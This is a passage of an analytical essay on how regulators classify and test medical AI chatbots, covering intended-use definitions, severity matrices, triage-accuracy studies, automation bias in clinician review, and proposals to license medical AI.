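A maker could instead declare a few uses and block the rest, which would make the definition statement true. Weissman and colleagues' results suggest that a prompt isn't enough to block other uses. Better filters or a fixed set of permitted answers might work, particularly for a product that discusses only one drug.

A general assistant would need a filter that recognizes medical questions in any form, including "Is it OK if I take two of these tonight?" If each of OpenAI's 230 million weekly health users asked one question and the filter missed 1%, it would let through 2.3 million questions a week. A stricter filter would block more people who need to be told to call an ambulance.

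### Working backward from a task

*Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* (Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2025) proposes changing the order in which manufacturers reason. European rules currently expect a manufacturer to define the intended use and foreseeable misuse, estimate and reduce the risks, and then monitor the product after sale. The paper calls this "forward-walking."

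They illustrate the difficulty with an imaginary tool that helps general practitioners decide whom to refer for suspected lung cancer. Its maker intends it for patients aged 40 to 85 with common symptoms, and not for emergencies. One doctor asks it to examine an X-ray for signs of lung cancer, as intended. Another asks it to rule out a lung abscess, and the model does so. In effect, the tool now serves patients with any kind of lung disease, although its maker changed nothing.

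Onitiu and colleagues propose that the maker start with the people who will use the system, the new hazards it creates and the different uses it could have. The maker then works back to the options for each task, the trade-offs of adapting the model, and the risks that remain at scale, such as invented facts. The intended use is the conclusion of this analysis, and the maker has to justify it.

In the warfarin case, a maker could start with a patient who takes a harmful dose and ask how it happened. The model may not have had her latest clotting test result, a list of her other drugs or the strength of her tablets. The maker might conclude that the product should answer only when it has all three, and only within limits that a clinician has set. The definition statement would then be specific enough to classify the product.

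The method is useful for a company that has already chosen a medical task, and Onitiu and colleagues wrote it for models adapted to medicine. A general assistant has no chosen task, so its developer could work backward from warfarin, then insulin, then headaches, and never finish the list. The duty to manage these risks also applies only to devices, so a developer that disclaims any medical purpose has no legal reason to use the method.

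### Off-label use and reference books

Doctors often use authorized devices in ways the maker never listed, which is called off-label use. Ropes & Gray notes that this is generally legal and sometimes the standard of care. If regulators tolerate off-label use, perhaps they should also tolerate people asking a general chatbot about their health.

The comparison with off-label use fails because the woman asking about warfarin has none of the protections that make such use acceptable. FDA Law Blog's *Proposed Changes to the Device Intended Use Regulation* (2017) lists them: a professional with clinical experience who knows the patient, state licensing, the threat of malpractice suits, and reporting systems that also cover off-label uses. The chatbot also has no approved use for her question to depart from. The comparison holds up better when a doctor consults the chatbot, though Ong and colleagues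 warn that nobody can track off-label use of medical language models, and that voluntary reports from clinicians may miss harm.

Others compare chatbots to reference works, which regulators don't review however badly people use them. Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, took this position in a television interview in January 2026. In Fox Business' *FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation*, he grouped ChatGPT with Google as "simply providing information" and said the agency wouldn't shut such a tool down over one inaccurate result. He was describing the agency's priorities, and his comments don't change the definition of a device.

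The comparison is fair for a question such as "What does warfarin do?", because the answer is much the same for everyone and the reader has to work out what it means for them. The comparison weakens as the chatbot takes over that work. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* describes a shift from seeing language models as something like a health textbook to seeing them as tools that may influence clinical decisions. A drug handbook might explain what patients should generally do after a missed dose, but the chatbot can combine that advice with the woman's clotting results and tell her how many tablets to take tonight.

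## Severity when the condition is not known in advance

In the IMDRF matrix, the maker states the severity of the patient's situation before anyone uses the product. The maker of the stroke software can do this because hospitals run it only on patients with an acute stroke, whose situation is critical even if the software misreads the scan.

A chatbot has to infer the situation from what the user types. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) describes a user who feels dizzy and asks what to do. Self-care may be enough if the user then mentions a skipped meal and a quick recovery, but if the user mentions weakness on one side of the body, it is an emergency. The first message fits both situations, so the best reply is a follow-up question.

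A chatbot therefore has to estimate severity, and its estimate can be wrong. It may recommend less urgent care than the person needs (under-triage) or more urgent care (over-triage). The matrix does not account for either error because it treats severity as known.

### The ChatGPT Health study

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Medicine*, is the best-known test of this inference. The researchers began testing ChatGPT Health two days after OpenAI launched it. They wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. They ran each of the 60 cases 16 times, varying the patient's race and sex, obstacles to care such as limited insurance, and whether the patient passed on a friend's or relative's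 opinion of the symptoms.

ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels for each case: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians independently set the correct levels using clinical guidelines, and they agreed closely. They accepted either of two adjacent levels in 30 of the 60 cases. The main results come from the other 30, which had a single correct level.

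The product under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (51.6%), each time advising a visit within 24 to 48 hours. It over-triaged patients who could stay at home in 83 of 128 responses (64.8%), but sent none of them to the emergency department. It did better with cases of intermediate urgency, getting 93% right when the patient could wait weeks and 77% when the patient needed a doctor within two days.

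The 52% figure is a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general. All 64 responses come from four cases, which cover only two conditions: an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 misses. In a supplementary test on stroke, meningitis, severe allergic reactions and tears in the aorta, ChatGPT Health under-triaged none of 128 responses. The results fit the narrower conclusion, also drawn by Ramaswamy and colleagues, that the product recognized textbook emergencies but failed when the danger lay in how the illness was likely to progress. That is still a problem for the severity axis, since the IMDRF defines severity partly by how a disease progresses.

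Irrelevant details also changed the product's responses. One case described a man who had thought about taking a lot of pills. A banner linking to a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only his symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal laboratory results, even though such results don't make suicidal thoughts less dangerous.

The study covered one product over three days in January 2026, when the product ran on a version of GPT-5 mini. OpenAI may have changed the product's behavior since.

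### How the answer format changes the rate

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, objected that the original prompt resembled an exam. It made the product pick a letter, rely only on the message and ask no questions. They ran the same 60 cases, without the variations in race, sex and so on, through six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The rate of under-triage in the four emergency cases depended heavily on the format:

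| Patient's message | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Original exam format | 16.7% |
| Original wording | Free text | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter | 20.8% |

Two language models sorted the free-text answers into the four levels. For the rewritten messages, every answer they scored as a miss was only one level below emergency. Many of these answers gave a conditional plan. A typical reply to the diabetic patient with no test results was to check glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The physician who reviewed a sample of the answers didn't think the emergency department was the only defensible choice for the asthma patient, who could still speak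 in full sentences.

The reply shows that nobody should quote a rate based on four cases without describing the format, but it doesn't establish that the chatbots are safe. The models may have given different advice in different formats, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't fully separate this from a difference in scoring. They also tested the underlying models, not ChatGPT Health itself. Even a sensible conditional plan leaves part of the severity judgment to the patient.

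### Results from other chatbots

Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, found a much lower rate of under-triage in mental health. They gave each chatbot 112 written cases, each with all the relevant facts in one message. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5%, with wide uncertainty (1.8% to 15.9%). In about 97% of all their errors, the chatbots recommended more urgent care than the patient needed. When patients needed an assessment within a week, the chatbots chose the right level only about 20% of the time.

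The chatbots rated their own confidence as high 95.6% of the time, including for all 23 missed emergencies, so a maker couldn't use these ratings to find the cases that need a second look. Clinicians don't always agree on severity. When 50 of them rated the same cases, pairs of clinicians chose the same level only 63% of the time on average.

Test results in other areas mostly fall between these and the ChatGPT Health figure. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared answers to respiratory questions. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash under-triaged 8, and Grok 4.1 under-triaged 11. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* tested an assistant built specifically for symptom guidance, which under-triaged 28 of 406 urgent simulated cases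 (6.9%). The assistant failed the study's preset safety criterion because the upper limit of the confidence interval was 9.8% and had to be below 5%.

Results from primary care are somewhat reassuring. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2% and no reports of serious adverse events attributable to the tools. The lowest rate may reflect a stricter definition of under-triage.

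Most of these tests supply the patient's whole story at once. Hua and colleagues revealed it in stages and checked whether 11 models waited for enough information. Even when instructed to be brief, safe and action-oriented, the models asked for more information in only 33.5% of the answers where that was the right step, and they often recommended care too early. A chatbot that doesn't ask has to guess the severity from the first message. GPT-5.5 helped write the cases and scored the answers, and people reviewed only part of this work, so some of the apparent errors may be errors in the benchmark.

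Developers have since released stronger models, and the error rates have probably changed, but severity is still an estimate with any model.

### What the axis leaves out

The possible harm can be more severe than the patient's condition, so even a perfect estimate of the condition wouldn't be enough to judge it. Suppose a chatbot tells someone with a cold to take a dangerous dose of acetaminophen. The condition is non-serious, so the matrix would put the advice in category II at most, but the dose could destroy the person's liver. The FDA's 2026 grid handles this case better because it includes the consequences of relying on a wrong output.

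The matrix also leaves out probability, the other half of risk under ISO 14971, and neither the matrix nor the FDA's grid has a term for the number of uses. The expected number of serious harms depends on both:

serious harms = uses × P(error) × P(serious harm, given an error)

The following example uses invented numbers:

| | Category IV product | Category I product |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1,000 | 100 million |
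| Uses with an error | 1% | 0.1% |
| Errors that do serious harm | Half | 1 in 10,000 |
| Serious harms | 5 | 10 |

The category I product does twice as much serious harm in total, although each use of the category IV product is 50,000 times as dangerous. A patient deciding whether to trust a product needs the risk per use, while a regulator deciding where to send a limited number of inspectors also needs the total. Neither figure includes benefits, which also grow with use. A product that people use 100 million times might prevent far more than 10 serious harms.

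More than 40 million people ask ChatGPT health care questions every day, according to OpenAI figures cited in Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* (2026). If 1 in 1,000 of them had an emergency and the chatbot under-triaged 5% of those emergencies, it would misjudge 2,000 a day. Both rates are assumptions, and many of the resulting delays in care would do no lasting damage.

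### Errors that many products share

If ten companies build symptom checkers on the same foundation model, and the model fails to recognize an unusual kind of heart attack, all ten products may miss it, but the matrix would still grade each product separately.

A second opinion is less useful when both apps share a model, although sharing doesn't change the average number of errors. Suppose two apps each miss 5% of emergencies. If their errors are independent, the chance that both miss a given emergency is 0.25% (0.05²). If they share a model and miss exactly the same cases, the chance is 5%, or 20 times as high.

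The evidence for shared errors is indirect. All 15 chatbots in the psychiatric study, from eight companies, tended to over-triage, but that doesn't show that they miss the same emergencies. Fraile Navarro and colleagues provide more direct evidence. When the asthma patient described only symptoms, none of the six models' free-text answers to the rewritten message counted as sending the patient to the emergency department. With the original wording, one of six did. However, their physician disputed the label for this case, so the models may have been right. A better test would check whether several products built on one model miss the same patients.

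### Harm that builds up over months

Some harms don't come from any single wrong answer. The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, discussed such harms on November 6, 2025. The agency asked the panel to consider a hypothetical prescription chatbot that provides therapy at home to adults with major depression who aren't seeing a therapist.

The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) lists missed signs of self-harm, unsafe advice, overuse and dependence among the committee's concerns. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) adds unhealthy parasocial relationships, in which a patient becomes attached to the chatbot as if it were a person. Anthony Becker, a military psychiatrist, told the committee about patients whose attachment to AI tools undermined their efforts to spend more time with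 people.

An assessor could read every reply in such a relationship and find nothing wrong, because the harm comes from the number of conversations and what they replace. The matrix accounts for neither how often one person uses a product nor how many people use it.

The patient's condition can also change during use. Committee members were more comfortable with a chatbot for mild symptoms than for moderate to severe depression. But Diana Zuckerman, a public speaker at the meeting, warned that vulnerable users may shift quickly from mild problems to a crisis. The FDA also noted in its briefing paper that a patient may become more symptomatic while using a device. A severity level that was right when the doctor prescribed the chatbot could be wrong three months later, and the chatbot may have contributed to the change.

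The committee thought current AI systems couldn't reliably assess the severity of depression or detect suicidality. The psychiatric study has since shown that chatbots recognize most emergencies when someone describes them fully in one message. It didn't test whether they notice a slow decline over many conversations, which a therapy chatbot would have to do.

Long use can also help people. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth told the committee about a randomized trial in which his team's chatbot, Therabot, improved symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders. Staff monitored every message for safety, so the trial doesn't show what happens without monitoring. The case for cumulative harm rests mostly on clinical experience and expert worry, and nobody at the meeting appears to have estimated how often such harm occurs. The committee called for tracking of overuse after launch and for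 long trials by independent investigators, which could provide an estimate.

### Leaving probability for later

The IMDRF can reply that the axis was never meant to measure risk by itself. The matrix ranks products for review, and the manufacturer works out probabilities afterward. In its 2025 document, the IMDRF treats its description of a product as an input to risk assessment and relies on ISO 14971 for risk management principles. It also lists how quickly a product can spread as one factor in its risk profile.

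This order makes sense because nobody knows before launch how many people will use a product, and the maker may have little data on its errors. If the category rose with sales, a popular product could need a new review even though its code hadn't changed. A stroke patient also deserves carefully tested software, even if only a few hundred people a year will need it.

The defense works well for the stroke software because its condition is known, its category is high, and the later analysis fills in the missing numbers. The defense is weaker for products in low categories, because a regulator may use the category to decide whether anyone outside the company checks that analysis. If a country exempted category I from outside review, the product in the invented example could cause 10 serious harms while only its maker had seen the calculation.

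An assessor can't settle the severity level for a chatbot before estimating probabilities, because the level the chatbot acts on depends on how likely it is to recognize an emergency. Separate analyses by ten makers also might not reveal that their products fail together.

A regulator could keep the matrix and also take scale into account, for example by requiring independent triage tests once a product passes a certain number of users. That would fit the view of the FDA's Pamela Scott, who told the November meeting that the principles of ISO 14971 should apply throughout a device's life. But the rule would cover only medical devices, so a general chatbot that regulators don't treat as one would not have to be tested, however many users it had.

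## Whether a human check lowers the risk

The IMDRF matrix, the European guidance and the FDA's grid all give some credit for leaving a decision to a person. The credit depends on four premises about the person doing the checking:

- They can tell when an output is wrong.
- They have time to look.
- They catch errors often enough to matter.
- They can do something about an error once they find it.

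Any of these conditions can fail on its own. An emergency doctor may have the expertise to spot a bad recommendation but only seconds to read it. In the IMDRF's diabetes example, the clinician never sees the patients the program fails to flag, so the clinician can't correct those errors.

The schemes also assume that the person won't spoil outputs that were right. Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, c the share of wrong outputs the person corrects, and w the share of correct outputs the person turns into mistakes. Then:

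final error rate = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w

The check lowers the error rate only if e × c is greater than (1 − e) × w. Suppose a reviewer corrects half of all wrong outputs (c = 0.5) and spoils 2% of the right ones (w = 0.02). If the software is wrong 20% of the time (e = 0.2), the review cuts the error rate to 11.6%. If the software is wrong only 2% of the time, the same reviewer raises the error rate to about 3%. The formula counts every mistake equally, regardless of how much harm it does.

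### The exclusion for clinical decision support

American law relies on these premises most heavily when it excludes some clinical decision support, meaning software that helps health professionals make decisions about patients. Software that qualifies isn't a device at all, so it needs no FDA review. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance dated January 29, explains the four criteria, all of which the software must meet:

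1. It doesn't analyze medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns from sensors.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

Mammography software fails Criterion 1 no matter how carefully a radiologist checks it. For a language model that advises doctors based on written records, much depends on Criterion 4.

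To meet Criterion 4, the FDA recommends that makers identify the intended users and patients, list the inputs, describe in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm, and point out missing data. One of its examples is a program that uses practice guidelines to list treatment options for kidney failure. It shows how the patient's details match the guidelines, so a doctor can compare the two.

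The FDA also expects automation bias, people's tendency to over-rely on a suggestion from an automated system, to increase when a decision is urgent. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore fails Criterion 4. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency moved this limit from Criterion 3 without defining "time critical." The FDA's examples give some idea of the boundary. The agency may choose not to enforce its requirements for a program that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events, but not for one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

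The January guidance also extends enforcement discretion to programs that give a single recommendation, such as one specific antibiotic, if only one option is clinically appropriate. This puts more weight on the doctor's review, because the doctor only has to agree with the recommendation rather than choose from a list. The agency made the changes without seeking public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) describes as unusual for revisions of this size.

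Software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers doesn't qualify for the exclusion. For software aimed at professionals, the test is whether the maker intends it to allow a review. The maker doesn't have to show that doctors carry out the review or catch errors when they do, although the FDA thinks some makers may need usability testing.

### When the reasons are plausible but wrong

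The kidney program's match with the guidelines is the actual reason for its recommendation. A language model's explanation is more generated text, which may not describe what led to the answer and can leave things out. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on cases drawn from real requests for specialist advice. Individual models made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an important test. A doctor can check every sentence of an incomplete plan without noticing what is missing.

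Explanations might still help doctors verify a diagnosis, the hope behind *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. The results so far are not encouraging. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't eliminate the effect. Fluent, assured language may also make people trust a model too much, but the review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested this directly.

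*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of Criterion 4. The researchers built CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites its sources. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

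The citations helped when CORA was right and hurt when it was wrong. In 48 decisions, the physician started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

These physicians had reviewed the basis for the recommendation, as Criterion 4 intends, and the review misled many of them. They had some reason to trust the citations, since CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found a supporting source, compared with 65.8% of the others. But the number of questions was small, and the researchers didn't assign supportive citations at random, so part of the difference could be because the questions without them were harder.

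### Physicians given wrong advice

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. In medicine, *Augmentation or erosion?* takes its clearest estimate of the effect from an older mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

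A 2025 randomized trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, found a similar problem with a chatbot. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT.

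Physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed advice scored 73.3%. The gap was 11.6 percentage points, or 14 after adjustment. The flawed advice contained errors in only three of the six cases, so the effect on those cases was probably larger. If the two groups scored the same on the other three, the unadjusted gap would correspond to about 23 points on the cases with errors.

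General training and a free choice about whether to use the tool didn't protect the physicians in this trial from flawed advice. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice.

### Clinicians with AI compared with AI alone

In most trials, AI helps clinicians on average, but the size of the benefit varies, and clinicians with AI often do no better than the AI alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes an early trial (Goh et al., 2024) in which a language model barely improved the scores of 50 physicians.

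In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) designed a way for physicians to work with a customized GPT-4, which compared its analysis with theirs and pointed out where they disagreed. Of the seventy American physicians who used it, some consulted it from the start, while others first wrote down their own answers. Both groups did better than physicians using conventional resources.

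| Study | Without AI | With AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 16 points above physicians without AI |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% to 90% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

The scores measure different things, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the difference between AI alone and physicians with AI wasn't statistically significant.

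The last figure in the table follows from the counts that Chanda and colleagues published. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions. The physicians answered correctly in 31 of the 92 cases where CORA was wrong, but incorrectly in 67 of the 644 where it was right. If they had accepted every answer from CORA, their final score would have been about 5 percentage points higher. However, the questions came from public benchmarks that may have been in the model's training data, so it might do worse with new patients.

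Either the physician or CORA started with the right answer in 94% of the decisions, so a team that always recognized the right answer could have beaten both. Wu and colleagues found a similar missed opportunity in a randomized study of 101 American physicians. Access to GPT-5.4 improved the physicians' plans for managing patients, but they often left out good suggestions and still scored below leading models working alone. If they had added every appropriate suggestion from the chatbot to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than GPT-5.4 as they had used it.

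Breast screening is one case where people and software do better together. In the GEMINI study, reported in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, software flagged 1,345 mammograms for an extra look by senior readers, who recalled 55 of the women and found 11 additional cancers. These cancers would have gone unnoticed at that screening without the software, but the clinic would have recalled all 1,345 women if the readers had not reviewed the flagged mammograms.

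### Members of the public as the check

When a patient uses a chatbot alone, the patient is the only human check. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this arrangement with 1,298 adults in the UK in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). Each participant imagined being the patient in a written scenario, named possible conditions and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home.

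When given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, and named a relevant condition more often.

Much of the loss happened before anyone had an answer to check. In 16 of 30 closely examined conversations, the participant's first message left out important information. The models' responses included a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of all conversations, and participants then often failed to include it in their final answer. Two users described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain to a model, but one got advice to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark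 room. The second user had no obvious way of knowing that the advice was wrong.

The researchers collected the data in 2024, and current models may ask better questions. The study is still relevant to the disagreement between the FDA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce over whether patient-facing tools are riskier, because it shows that a model's score alone can greatly overstate how much the model helps patients. It doesn't show that chatbots led people to choose worse actions than they would have chosen without one.

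### Readers who overrule correct warnings

A reviewer can also make the result worse by rejecting good advice. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of an esophageal condition that can lead to cancer, found that examiners disregarded correct AI suggestions and made the wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases.

In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) measured both the benefits and the drawbacks of human review. In British breast screening, two people read each mammogram, and a further review called arbitration settles disagreements. The researchers replaced the second reader with Google's software for 45,602 past screenings, and 22 readers working in pairs arbitrated under their centers' usual rules. The researchers knew which women had developed cancer over the following 39 months.

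The first reader and the software together correctly cleared 88.2% of the women without cancer. Arbitration raised that to 96.8%, which means roughly 3,900 fewer unnecessary recalls. But the arbitrators also overruled the software on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. The share of cancers diagnosed between screenings that this process would have caught early fell from 32.4% to 8.8%.

Xi and Golden (2026), writing for Google in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, say that the arbitrators "mistakenly overruled" these warnings. That is a little unfair to the arbitrators. Experts had marked the true location of the cancer for 84 of the 93 women, and in 36 of those cases the software had pointed to the wrong place. A reader who examines the spot the software marked and finds nothing has checked properly.

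The final results with the software were about as good as those with two human readers, and the readers would have needed 36% to 44% less time. The human review was useful, but it removed most of the software's advantage in finding cancers early.

### Whether supervised use belongs in a lower tier

A regulator who rates supervised use as less risky than autonomous use is comparing the same software with and without a reviewer. The relevant comparison is therefore between clinicians using AI and AI alone, and in the studies above, clinicians using AI usually scored lower. Taken at face value, those scores would justify ranking some autonomous products as safer than supervised ones.

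There are good reasons to keep the human check. Most of these studies used written cases that gave the model all the relevant facts, while a clinician in practice has also seen the patient and may know something the model wasn't given. Many of the scores also give no extra weight to dangerous mistakes, so a reviewer who introduces ten trivial errors and stops one fatal overdose would lower the score despite being worth having. People can also stop a system that starts failing in a new way after an update.

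Supervised use is a sensible lower tier for a product whose error rate is still unknown, but the lower tier becomes dangerous if it lets a maker test less. Suppose a regulator accepts software that is wrong 6% of the time because it expects reviewers to catch 90% of the errors, so that errors reach only 0.6% of patients. If reviewers catch only about a third, as the physicians using CORA did, errors reach 4%. Autonomous software that is wrong 2% of the time would be in a higher tier, yet half as many errors would reach patients.

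### What would make a check count

A reviewer needs information the software didn't supply. The GEMINI readers dismissed over half of the extra flags after looking at the women's earlier mammograms, which the software hadn't considered. This information can also mislead reviewers. In the study by Warren and colleagues, earlier images were available for 75% of the cancers that readers wrongly dismissed, compared with about half of all the cases they arbitrated with the software.

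The reviewer and the software should also form their judgments independently. Everett and colleagues told their GPT-4 system to analyze each case before considering the physician's answers, but the transcripts suggested that those answers influenced it anyway. A safer design would withhold the physician's answers until the model has finished its analysis.

The time a reviewer needs depends on what they have to verify. Readers take about a minute to give an opinion on a routine mammogram, while the physicians in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case and still accepted errors. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to verify. A maker could measure how long proper verification takes and compare that with the time clinicians have on an ordinary day.

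Training has to cover the errors the product makes, since 20 hours of general AI training wasn't enough. Expertise in the disease also helps, but the people who benefit most from AI may be the least able to check it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, model output improved the diagnoses of less-experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and that improvement shrank greatly when the output was biased.

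The maker should also measure how often reviewers override the software and whether they are right to do so. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians rejected 20.8% of the recommendations that differed from their own diagnosis. When they rejected one of these, their final diagnosis was correct in only 31.7% of cases, compared with 95.9% when they accepted it. The override rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers are correcting errors. A very low rate could mean that the software is excellent or that nobody is reading the output.

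A maker could measure c and w directly by testing reviewers on a mix of planted errors and outputs known to be correct. If reviewers caught all of 29 planted errors, the maker could be about 95% confident that they catch at least 90% of errors of that kind (0.9²⁹ is about 0.047). The result would hold only for similar errors and working conditions, and people who know they are in a test may check more carefully than they would at the end of a long shift.

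## Testing competence instead of classifying uses

A regulator could also grade a broad system by what it can do, whatever its maker says it is for. Countries already license doctors in roughly this way. A licensing board tests a sample of a new doctor's knowledge, requires a period of supervised work, and can later take the license away. Several groups of researchers want similar treatment for medical AI, and the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper adapts their idea to medical devices.

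Competence testing appeals to regulators because nobody can test a chatbot on everything a patient might type. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the FDA's view that the range of inputs and outputs may be too large for the kind of sampling that worked for older software. Competence testing also uses a sample, but it treats each test case as evidence of an ability, such as recognizing an emergency, that should carry over to untested cases. Much of the disagreement is over whether that inference holds for AI.

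### Proposals to license medical AI

In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* article, Freyer, Jayabalan, Kather and Gilbert called for regulatory reform for autonomous AI agents. *Researchers present regulatory solutions for safe implementation of AI in medicine*, a release from their research center, EKFZ for Digital Health, describes a growing mismatch between what these agents can do and the device rules in the US and Europe. In a statement published by TU Dresden (2025), Gilbert urged regulators to start preparing now and to give developers clear requirements. According to Innolitics, the FDA cites the *Nature Medicine* article and two later American ones as sources for its approach.

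In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) responded to a bill in Congress that would let AI prescribe drugs without human sign-off. They thought independent practice might still be premature, but they proposed a license modeled on a clinician's. An AI system would take national board examinations and then complete a supervised "residency" at accredited health centers. Its license would specify which functions it could perform, for which patients and with how much autonomy. Each hospital would decide which of these to allow locally. The system would take updated tests every year, and a digital licensing board could put it on probation, demand fixes or suspend it.

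Bakul Patel of Google and David Blumenthal of Harvard published a similar plan in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2026. Craven (2026) reports in *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools* that they would treat generative AI "as a novel form of intelligence, not a traditional medical device." The AI would have to pass certification exams, work under expert clinicians, and be retrained and recertified over time. They leave open whether the FDA or a new public-private board would certify it. Google develops such models and could benefit from an alternative to device regulation, although the plan wouldn't necessarily be more lenient.

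Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel gave the most specific requirements in *JAMA* in April 2026. Bergman explained them to Penn LDI with the example of an AI system providing primary care at a rural clinic with few or no physicians left. The system would have to score at or above the median of recent human test-takers on all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination, and on any relevant specialty exams. This is stricter than the standard for doctors, about half of whom score below the median on any one step. The system would then treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its cases. Its license would cover a defined scope, such as taking histories and recommending next steps but not prescribing, and would expire after a year or two unless renewed. A new federal office, funded by developers' fees, would run the process.

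Current models would probably pass the written exams easily, so clinicians would have to catch most of the problems during the supervised period. Physicians in the automation bias trials often failed to notice mistakes, and Chevon Rariy, a member of the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, told Craven that it isn't realistic to ask burnt-out clinicians to audit every output. A residency would therefore need reviewers with protected time.

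### The FDA's ten benchmark elements

The FDA's version starts with benchmarking, meaning non-clinical tests that a maker can run in large numbers. Innolitics lists ten elements in four groups:

| Group | Element | What testers would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognizing emergencies | How soon the device escalates as a case worsens, and whether it escalates too much or too little |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Whether manipulation or a long conversation draws it off its task, and whether it refuses reasonable requests |
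| Safety | Knowing its limits | False confidence about disputed or outdated information |
| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, special groups of patients |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analyzing information | Useful follow-up questions, and diagnoses it settles on too early |
| Clinical proficiency | Calculation | Doses adjusted for weight or kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values |
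| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Plain language, empathy, pressure on the user, encouragement of automation bias |
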